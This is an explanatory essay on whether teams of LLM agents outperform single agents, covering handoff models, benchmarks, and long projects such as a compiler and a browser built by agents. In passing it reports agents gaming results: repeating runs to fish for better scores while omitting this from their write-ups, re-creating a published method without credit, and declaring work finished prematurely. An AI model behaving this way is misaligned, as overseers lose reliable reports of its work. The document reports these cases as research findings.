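A team loses information when its members send one another messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this into a mathematical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent would have in its context, and M the messages that a team derives from C. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

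I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing can discard information about the answer but can't create it. An ideal reader of C could always write the team's messages itself and then do whatever the team would have done with them, so it can never do worse.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, single agents were right 41.8% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% for teams that passed intermediate results along a chain of agents and 38.8% for teams of debating agents. With 10,000 tokens, the debating teams nearly matched single agents, at 42.0% against 42.6%, but the chains still did worse, at 38.7%. Single agents also used fewer thinking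 tokens than the teams.

On one set of questions, the chain of agents explored about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never considered, but more often it drifted away from the question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right on 124 questions that the chain got wrong, and the chain was right on 72 that the single agent got wrong.

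The inequality describes an ideal reader. A real model may do worse with a full record than with a good summary, as the stronger models did in the handoff experiments when they took over a weaker model's work. Tran and Kiela allow for this. When they replaced 30% of the words in the context with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics never put the chain ahead. *PACE* (2026) limits the argument more generally to cases where the token budgets are equal and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. A task may also need separate contexts or tools that run in parallel.

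The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's research system. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), it outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the result doesn't contradict Tran and Kiela. Epoch AI sees the extra tokens as part of the advantage, because a single agent could not have used so many well in one context. Running searches in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, and a customer in a hurry may be willing to pay more for that speed.

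### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

Anchan and Sen argue that the two sides disagree partly because they make different assumptions about long contexts. If an agent works equally well however much is in its context, every handoff is a pure loss and one agent should do everything. If accuracy falls as the context fills, a fresh agent makes fewer mistakes, and a handoff is worthwhile when that benefit outweighs the loss from the handoff.

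Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. An agent that takes over starts with the instructions and a 300-token note. The model measures the risk in a step with c tokens of context as

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)) = 0.002 + 0.000005 · c

where ε(c) is the chance that the step fails. Adding up g over all the steps gives minus the logarithm of the chance that every step succeeds. A fresh agent fails about 1% of the time per step. An agent working alone fails 5% of the time at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the hundredth. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the total, which is roughly a 2% chance of losing something essential. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

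Suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction. At step t, the agent working alone carries 400(t − 1) tokens of earlier work, while the new agent carries a 300-token note. The new agent's lower risk is therefore worth 0.002(t − 1) − 0.0015, and the handoff costs 0.02. The handoff first pays for itself at step 12, but the team still has to make up for its earlier losses. Over L transactions, its total advantage is

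(L − 1)(0.001 · L − 0.0215)

which is positive from 22 transactions upwards.

Handing over after every transaction is more often than necessary. If h is the cost of a handoff, and λk is how much each step adds to the risk of every later one, the best length for a piece of a long ledger is about

√(2h / λk) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5 transactions

With pieces of this size, dividing the work starts to help on much shorter ledgers. In a ledger of eight transactions, one handoff in the middle does slightly better than none. Because the best piece length grows with the square root of the handoff's overhead, quadrupling that overhead only doubles the length. The table shows the model's results for a ledger of 100 transactions.

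| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 (no division) | 0 | 0.002% |

Splitting the task makes success about 8,000 times as likely in this example, but the best team still fails five times in six. The team would also need to check its work. The model uses a fixed overhead for each handoff, although a longer piece of the task may need a longer handoff note.

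The agents in this example work one at a time. A single agent that periodically cleared its context and continued from its own note would get the same benefit with the same handoff overhead. Anchan and Sen therefore see the decision as one about how to manage context, and the number of agents as incidental.

### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then ran a real ledger task with the model gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number. For example, a release returned the amount of a hold placed three to twelve steps before, so the agent had to find that amount in its context or in the handoff note. Each agent in the team handled five transactions and left a handoff note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

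The agent working alone became much less accurate as its context grew, getting 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens and 71% with more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen measured how much handoffs hurt performance on a separate set of ledgers. From these measurements, they calculated that the team should start to outperform the single agent at about 10 transactions, and predicted how often each system would succeed with 20, 50 and 100.

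Their predictions left out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too. The middle columns show how often a system got all the other transactions right and carried the balance correctly through every handoff. The last two columns show how often the final balance was exactly right.

| Transactions | One agent (predicted, observed) | Team (predicted, observed) | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, team |
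|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46%, 50% | 61%, 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1%, 6% | 27%, 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0%, 0% | 7%, 11% | 0% | 10% |

The team won at every length, and the predictions were within nine percentage points of the results. The predictions used no team runs on the test ledgers, so their accuracy is stronger evidence than the wins alone. But all three lengths were well past 10, so the experiment didn't test where the advantage begins. The estimate of how much handoffs hurt the team was also very uncertain, and its 95% interval included zero. Anchan and Sen settled some details of the analysis after all the runs had finished.

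Although both systems had the same token limit per step, the team generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent on 20-transaction ledgers, mostly in its notes. On 100-transaction ledgers, the two systems generated about the same number, but the team read only a tenth as many tokens because the single agent reread its growing context at every step. Dividing long work can therefore reduce both computation and errors.

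Accuracy does not always fall like this. In an earlier trial, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems, and the model got about as many wrong as it did without the prose. But as the prose got longer, the model more often did not put its answer in the required form. This never happened without the prose, but it happened in a quarter of the responses with the most prose. A team would gain nothing on the arithmetic, but it might follow the instructions better.

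### Which tasks gain from several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison so far. It tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with nine models from three companies. The agents in a team worked independently, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or both reported to an orchestrator and talked directly to each other. The table shows the average success of single agents and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

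| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions could be split into separate parts. One agent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or assessed the effects on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. In the *Minecraft* tasks, each action depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though both took almost no effort to check, and used its budget on messages.

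These two sets of tasks were about equally complex by the researchers' own measure, so complexity alone does not decide whether a team of agents helps, even though it was what mattered in Almaatouq's experiment. The room-assignment problems grew more complex without becoming a strict sequence of steps, which may be why the human groups could benefit.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. However, the statistical term that produces the 45% threshold is no longer clearly significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The small gain in office work is an exception to the rule.

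The agents in these experiments shared a budget of only about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and coordination takes up a large part of a budget that small. The largest team had nine agents, and with one model, performance peaked at seven. Projects that take people months have far larger budgets and records too long for any context window, so they may suit teams better than these results suggest.

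A team's structure also affects its performance. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) organized agents like a company, with executives to plan the work, others to draft and review answers, and a final layer to check the output. This hierarchy used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than a team of equals in every test. It gave better answers on two of three sets of questions, but on the third it did worse with two of the three models. It also used several times as many tokens as a single agent, so its wins over single agents don't settle the dispute over whether teams do better on equal token budgets.

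### Who designs the division

A team may do badly because the work was divided badly. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design teams of agents automatically. It compared them with asking a single model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. This simple method usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of advanced mathematics problems, where some automatic designs helped the strongest models.

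The researchers then created a task that suited a team. Each problem contained 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The model had to work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit, and who got there first or last. An expert-designed team read the question and gave each investor's trades to separate agents, which extracted the prices and did the calculations. The team then compared the results.

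With GPT-5, the single-model method solved 57.0% of the problems and the expert's team solved 96.5%. According to Anchan and Sen, the total cost rose only from $478 to $555. The best automatic design raised GPT-5's score by six percentage points, at almost twice the cost. With the older model GPT-4o, the expert's team hardly helped, because its agents kept making mistakes in their own small pieces of the work.

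Part of the expert's gain came from ordinary code, which assigned the work and made the final comparison without error. The experts had also designed the task, so they knew exactly how to divide it. The result supports Wentworth's view that finding a good division is the hard part, and shows how much a good division can improve performance.

The automatic systems often produced groups of agents that didn't really work as teams. In one system, agents built on GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. In another, half of the final designs consisted of asking the same question three times and combining the answers. In a third system, an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning nearly always chose between the same two methods, whatever the task.

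### Agents that work on the same code

Software projects are harder to divide than financial questions because workers often need to change the same files. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to each add a different feature to the same program. In one example, one agent changed how a program saved images while the other added backups to the same process. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if the researchers could merge their changes and the result passed the tests for both features.

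Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features itself. Messaging each other reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents ignored direct questions, sent information too late for their partner to use, and broke promises about which parts of the code they would change. Some rewrote their partner's work, expecting the two versions to merge cleanly.

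These tasks gave the pairs all the difficulties of teamwork and few of its benefits. The researchers chose features that overlapped, and both were small enough for one agent, so a sensible manager would have given them to one worker. The experiment measures how badly agents coordinated when they had to, but it provides little evidence about whether a team should take on a project too large for one agent's context.

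Anthropic's game-building experiment was closer to such a project. Teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online text-based fantasy game that people could explore freely. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and they shared a forum and a code repository. As teams grew, a smaller share of their proposed changes made it into the game, especially with older models. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged or closed few of them. The agents abandoned many changes that conflicted with one another.

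Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. Keeping to separate files can be reasonable, since Parnas recommended dividing programs so that programmers could work independently. But the pieces still have to be made into a good game, and no team managed that. All the games ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling controls. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, which a single agent would presumably share. It did not report what one agent could build in the same time, so the experiment cannot show whether the teams did worse.

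In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of such teams. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they examined more than 200 records of agents at work and found 14 kinds of failure. About 42% of failures came from how the system specified tasks and roles, 37% from misalignment between agents, and 21% from poor checking.

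Many of these failures would also affect an agent working alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to its own agents' work. The most common failure was repeating a step without making progress (15.7%), followed by acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%). Withholding information from another agent accounted for only 0.8%. Counting failures in teams therefore does not show how many a single agent would have avoided.

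### Fewer agents or better teamwork

Some developers recommend avoiding teams where possible. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that every action contains decisions nobody writes down. In its example, two subagents build a copy of *Flappy Bird*. One draws a background in the style of *Super Mario Bros.*, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Both follow their instructions, but neither can see the other's choices. Cognition preferred a single agent that works through the whole task in order, with another model to condense the agent's history when it gets too long.

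The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, have also defended single agents, partly because fixed roles suit some tasks and hinder others. Anthropic's advice in 2026 included merging subagents back into one agent's loop. Jwalapuram and colleagues report that the company's January guidance recommended several agents only where separate contexts bring clear benefits, such as keeping distracting material away from an agent, doing work in parallel, or giving agents different instructions and tools.

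Epoch AI replies that today's teams are a poor guide because developers have mostly relied on elaborate instructions to make agents cooperate. Anthropic's prompt for its research system, for instance, specified how many subagents to use. Developers once had to tell models to think step by step, until training made this unnecessary. Epoch AI expects the same to happen with teamwork, as agents learn by trial and error how to divide a task, how many helpers to call on, and what to do when their work conflicts. It also believes that most economically important tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, but acknowledges that the proportion is unknown.

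Some evidence suggests that teamwork improves with newer models. Mythos 5 lost far less in the hidden-profile discussions than other Claude models, and Sonnet 5 was the first to share files successfully in the game experiment. Neither result shows that training in cooperation caused the improvement. The trained orchestrator in Jwalapuram's study suggests that such training can produce a fixed habit instead of good judgement about when to divide a task.

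Anchan and Sen predict that as models get better at using long contexts, a single agent will remain the better choice for longer tasks. Better teamwork would make handoffs easier and favour dividing work into shorter pieces. Which effect is larger will probably depend on the task. The single agent that Cognition recommends avoids conflicts between agents working at the same time, but on a project too long for its context window, it still has to hand over to itself by continuing from a condensed history.

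## Long projects that teams of AI agents have carried out

According to the argument from organizations, AI agents can finish projects much longer than their own time horizon. In early 2026, several developers tested this by giving agents whole software projects that would take people months or years.

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that can handle the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes a web browser written by hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company known for its AI coding tool. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried two even larger projects, which he discusses without naming them in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering). For contrast,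 the last column of the table covers an attempt at open-ended research, from Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

| | Compiler | Web browser | Greenblatt's two projects | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compile the Linux kernel | Display web pages | Software worth 3 to 30 person-years | Invent a better way to train language models |
| Agents | 16 | Several hundred at once | Not given | One per attempt |
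| Duration | Two weeks | One week for the main run | Not given | 3,000 hours of chip time each |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not given | Not given | Thousands of dollars |
| Division of work | Agents chose their own tasks | Planners gave tasks to workers | An orchestrator ran the agents | None |
| Records | Progress files and notes on failed attempts | A handoff note for each task | Not given | A final write-up |
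| Checks | Test suites and an existing compiler | Software builds and time limits | Tests and performance measures | Benchmark scores |
| Human help | Carlini built the tests and scaffold | Lin's team revised the instructions between runs | One to two hours of written guidance, then reminders | Epoch AI set the task and the baseline |
| Result | Compiles Linux and passes 99% of most test suites | Almost entirely runnable | 3 to 12 months of useful work | At most 15% of the gain from a human paper |
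| Known defects | Slow output, some borrowed parts | Early design unfit for a full browser | Bugs, missing features, poor code | Misleading claims of success |

All four software projects used models that are now several generations old, so newer ones would probably do better.

### A compiler without a manager

Carlini's scaffold ran each agent in an endless loop, starting a new session with an empty context window whenever the previous one ended. There was no orchestrator, and the agents could not message one another. Each agent chose its next task and claimed it by saving a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged its work with the other agents' work and deleted the file.

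Sixteen agents running for two weeks is about 5,400 agent-hours, at less than $4 an hour. They ran nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted under three hours if the agents worked without a break.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. The agents worked on whatever the tests reported, so a bad test would lead them to work on the wrong problem. He designed the tests around the agents' weaknesses. Long printouts would have filled their context windows, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. The agents also couldn't track time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it tell whether it had broken something. Samples varied between agents so that the team still covered all the tests.

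While hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, each agent could work on a different one. But the Linux kernel was a single enormous test, and the team got stuck on it. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini got them moving again with GCC, a long-established open-source compiler. The kernel consists of many files, and different compilers can handle different files. His new test compiled most of them with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the agents' share. If it failed, the test could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. Suppose that one file out of 1,024 exposes a bug. If each trial halves the number of suspects, ten trials are enough to find it. The agents could then work on different bugs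 in different files. (Some bugs appeared only when two particular files came together, and these took a further search.)

Before the change, the agents could learn only that something was wrong, not which part. Comparison with GCC let them check parts separately, much as a person could open the safe in Simon's parable one dial at a time if each dial clicked when set correctly.

Late in the project, agents often broke one feature while adding another, so Carlini introduced stricter checks to prevent this. He also tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. For example, on ordinary PC processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode that limits the code to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for this part, so GCC compiles it instead.

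Critics have focused on the compiler's inefficient output and lack of originality. Even with all its optimizations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimizations off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. According to programmer Simon Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed but thought it resembled "a competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate team might write.

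In the project's defense, Carlini himself listed these limits, including the slow output and the borrowed parts, in the announcement, which presented the project as a test of what the model could just barely do. His list was already available when Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) told readers to expect caveats.

That answers any charge of concealment, but the compiler's lack of originality still matters. Though the agents had no internet access, their model had presumably been trained on a lot of published compiler code. Most of what companies build is unoriginal too, so a textbook compiler still counts as a long project. But Carlini could find thorough tests and another working compiler only because people had already built compilers, and a team building something new would have neither.

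### The structures that Cursor tried

Lin began with a single agent and a detailed plan. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the overall project, got stuck on complicated details and kept announcing that it had finished. Giving separate tasks to several agents was faster but worked hardly any better, because the agents could not communicate.

Lin's team then had agents of equal rank coordinate through one shared file that listed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents worked only as fast as one to three. A version without locks reduced the waiting but not the confusion. The agents also preferred small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a difficult part of the browser. Carlini's agents used locks successfully, perhaps because each task had its own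 lock. An agent that couldn't lock one task could take another instead of waiting.

The next design separated the roles. A planner laid out the work, a lead agent called the executor assigned it to workers, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and nobody could revise the plan partway through. Lin's team then removed the judge and let the executor plan as it went. The executor now had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when to stop. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project complete.

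In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole browser and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its own part in the same way. Workers are not told about the larger system and do not communicate with one another. Each works on a separate copy of the code and sends the planner that requested the task one note, which includes any doubts and discoveries. The planner can change its plan after reading the note.

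Valentine's flash organizations had a similar structure, with short tasks at the bottom and people above who kept revising the plan. Lin's team had deliberately avoided assuming that a design based on human organizations would work, so the resemblance is some evidence for the argument. Lin suggests that the structure emerged from the models, which nobody had explicitly trained to work this way. But people who knew how software teams operate chose the design after watching the alternatives fail.

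### Living with errors

Lin's team also dropped an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At its peak the system saved about 1,000 changes an hour. At that rate, if a full check took five minutes, more than 80 other changes would arrive in the meantime.

For the same reason, the team stopped requiring every change to be completely correct. Under that rule, one typo could stop all work while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. After the change, agents could leave small errors for others to fix, and Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady. He recommends a final clean-up before release.

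A simple model shows why errors need not pile up. If agents introduce *a* errors an hour and repair a share *r* of the existing ones each hour, the number of errors settles at

a / r

Suppose that agents make 1,000 changes an hour, which add 50 errors, and repair half of all existing errors in that time. The total settles at 100, because agents then repair 50 errors an hour, as many as they add. Errors do much less damage here than in the worked example of the 1,000-hour project, where one bad piece that got past its check ruined everything. Lin does not publish the error rates, so these numbers are illustrative. The total settles only if agents can see the errors and keep up with them. If they can repair only 40 an hour, however many there are, the total grows without limit.

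Lin traces the browser's most serious faults, which were harder to spot than a typo that stops the software from building, to the instructions. When the team told agents to implement the web's technical standards, the agents spent time on obscure features that few pages use. Nobody had told them that pages should load quickly, so the team had to add explicit requirements and time limits. The first version worked without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, but its design could not be extended into a full browser.

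A later run did better with clearer instructions. The agents reorganized the code into many self-contained packages, as Parnas would have advised. This left the browser badly broken, but they had most of it working again within a few days. The new structure cut the time they spent waiting for the software to build, and output rose severalfold.

### Agents that write their own tests

Greenblatt's projects suggest that a team of agents does not always need tests written by someone else. The agents can write their own tests and performance measures, then improve the program against them until the budget runs out. A bad decision along the way wastes time but rarely ruins the project, since later results make it visible. Several agents can write separate tests, so that one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to affect the whole project.

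Greenblatt judged that the agents' program in one project beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects and fell short in others. The program in the second project was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Greenblatt did not name either project, so other people cannot easily check these judgements.

Greenblatt estimates that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. That is at most a third of the job if the projects would take people 3 to 30 person-years. But even three months is about 500 working hours, nearly 20 times the longest horizon that METR reported for public models in November 2026, and Greenblatt was using older models.

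The agents needed some management. Greenblatt had to remind them which measures mattered most, push them to continue when they thought they had finished, and ask them to tidy their code, although the original instructions already covered this. Many of the mistakes were obvious to a person who knew little about the details but kept the whole project in mind. Greenblatt thinks 15 minutes of advice a day would help a great deal, although the agents were not very good at using the advice they got.

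Agents using the same scaffold achieved much less on a difficult AI research task. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, even though they could easily measure their results there too. They mostly made small adjustments, because they were poor at finding good ideas and at judging which ones deserved more time.

### Research that agents could measure but not do

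Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, tested more directly whether agents can do original research by asking them to match a discovery they had not seen. A recent paper had introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a technique of their own that beat a strong existing method.

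Sol's technique appeared to copy older ones. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of the paper's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents had a score to aim for, but training results vary by chance, and the agents took advantage of this by repeating almost identical runs. If a useless technique is as likely to score above the baseline as below it, one run will look like an improvement half the time, but the best of five runs will do so 97% of the time. Repeating runs would not help on a test that gives the same result every time. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out altogether.

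Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly re-creating the published technique, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to build the technique but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. So the agents had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

### Businesses and office work

Running a business also provides a score, profit, but it arrives late and gives little indication of which decision was wrong. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Newer models with better tools did much better in a second trial. Anthropic credited part of the improvement to fixed procedures,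 such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, acting as chief executive, didn't help much.

More recently, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. He did this around the model's launch in November, too recently to show whether an agent can keep a company going. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds its remaining gaps harder to describe than those of earlier models because they are no longer simple errors. This presumably makes it harder to write tests for them too.

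In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to have six models do 11 of its own tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. They still count this as a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

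The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so few tokens that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A manager would probably have noticed the mistake, but an automatic test would have caught it only if somebody had anticipated it.

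The November round used newer models, but again none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

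They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for teams whose agents review one another. Epoch AI was testing models rather than organizations of agents, so a well-designed team might do better, but it isn't clear that extra copies of the same model would supply the missing judgement.

The share of such work that agents can do is rising quickly. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work on real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, with a paid professional's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines success as work at least as good as the professional's. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, achieved by Fable 5.

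### What the tests replaced

In the compiler project, tests largely took the place of the managers, specifications and reviewers that a company would use. Carlini's agents could see what needed doing from the list of failing tests, so they didn't need a manager to assign work. They could settle most questions about what the compiler should do by checking GCC's behaviour instead of asking a customer. New agents could run the tests to find out the state of the project, so they depended less on their predecessors' notes.

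Browsers have a similar advantage because public conformance suites contain many tests for whether a browser follows the web's standards. Willison, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, calls these suites the "cheat code" for building a browser. But they don't rank features by how many people need them, which is why Lin's agents could work hard on the wrong ones.

A reference program helps agents even more, because they can give it any input and see the correct output. In one benchmark, models rebuild existing software libraries with access to the original program, its documentation and sample tests. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of these libraries are collections of simple functions with little overall design, and that the training data contains plenty of examples. If so, success on the benchmark provides little evidence that agents can design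 a large system themselves.

The tests mostly moved the work of management to an earlier stage. Carlini decided what to measure, noticed when the tests no longer divided the work, and invented the comparison with GCC. Greenblatt chose the priorities, and Lin's team kept rewriting the instructions. For a product without a reference program, people may have to keep managing the agents throughout. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a five-month project at OpenAI in which agents wrote every line of a product that staff now use daily. People steered the agents, and the team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

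The agents also tended to do poorly on qualities that nobody tested. The compiler passes nearly all its tests but produces slow programs, Greenblatt's agents wrote poor code, and the browser was slow until Lin's team set time limits. Carlini, who used to look for security flaws in companies' products, worries that programmers will see the tests pass and release software that nobody has personally verified.

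None of these projects had a comparison group, so they do not show how much the tests contributed or whether a single agent could have done the same work more slowly. The closest thing to an experiment came when Carlini's team moved on to the Linux kernel. The same 16 agents stopped making progress when the tests no longer separated one bug from another, and started again once they could use GCC to do so. This is a single before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that the team was held back by a lack of informative tests rather than a lack of agents.

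### Could short-term staff have built the compiler?

The average session lasted less than three hours, so Carlini's project resembled a company that replaces its whole staff several times a day. People on such short contracts could probably have done some of this work. In the early stages, a skilled compiler programmer could have picked a failing test, fixed the fault and left, much as the crowd workers in the flash organizations did with their short tasks.

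They would have been far less efficient, because people are slow to learn unfamiliar work, as METR's contractors and Ought's participants were. Carlini's agents also had to reorient themselves in every session, but they read quickly and already knew a lot about compilers. An employer would struggle to find 2,000 compiler programmers for three-hour shifts, and could not hire them for $4 an hour.

The later stages would have been harder for temporary staff, because a programmer needs to understand how the parts of the compiler fit together to add a feature without breaking others. The agents had this trouble too, and Naur would have said it was because no one held the theory of the program. A permanent team of people would probably have moved ahead of the agents at this point.

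But how far the agents got also depended on the model, not only on the length of their sessions. When Carlini tried the project with the earlier Opus 4.5, the resulting compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. With Opus 4.6, the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, even though the agents still began every session with an empty context window.

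## The time horizon of a team and what it means for forecasts

Carlini's agents worked in sessions of under three hours and produced a compiler that might have taken one programmer a year. Their time horizon could therefore be a few hours or a year, depending on what the term means for a team. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate time horizons, so the choice of definition can move a predicted date by a year or two.

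### METR's latest figures

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the best model's horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in about September 2027 and one working year (2,000 hours) in about October 2028.

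Errors in measuring the horizon have a fairly small effect on these dates. METR estimates how long each task takes people, often from a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 would shift the dates by just over four months.

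The kind of work matters more. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure does not cover this kind of work.

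### Why one number is ambiguous for a team

METR runs a model in a scaffold, with a limit on tokens and time. Someone with a large project can also choose how many agents to run, how long each works before a fresh one takes over, and how much to spend in total. The same model may fail at the project with one set of choices and finish it with another, so the result depends on the organization and the budget as well as the model.

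METR avoids part of this problem by leaving out work that splits easily into independent pieces. The compiler is harder to exclude on those grounds because its parts depended on one another, yet agents with no memory of earlier sessions could still improve it.

It is also unclear how long such a project would take a person. Greenblatt estimated that the compiler would take one person roughly a year. A reader who found Anthropic's account of it too flattering would accept only that it replaced more than a month of work. METR can pay several people to attempt a ten-hour task, but few evaluators could afford to pay several people to each spend a year on the same program.

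### The decomposed time horizon

In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that agents already had time horizons of months or years on some kinds of software. A commenter replied that when the AI's budget is unlimited, it makes more sense to ask how many hours each person would need to work on the task if the supply of people were also unlimited.

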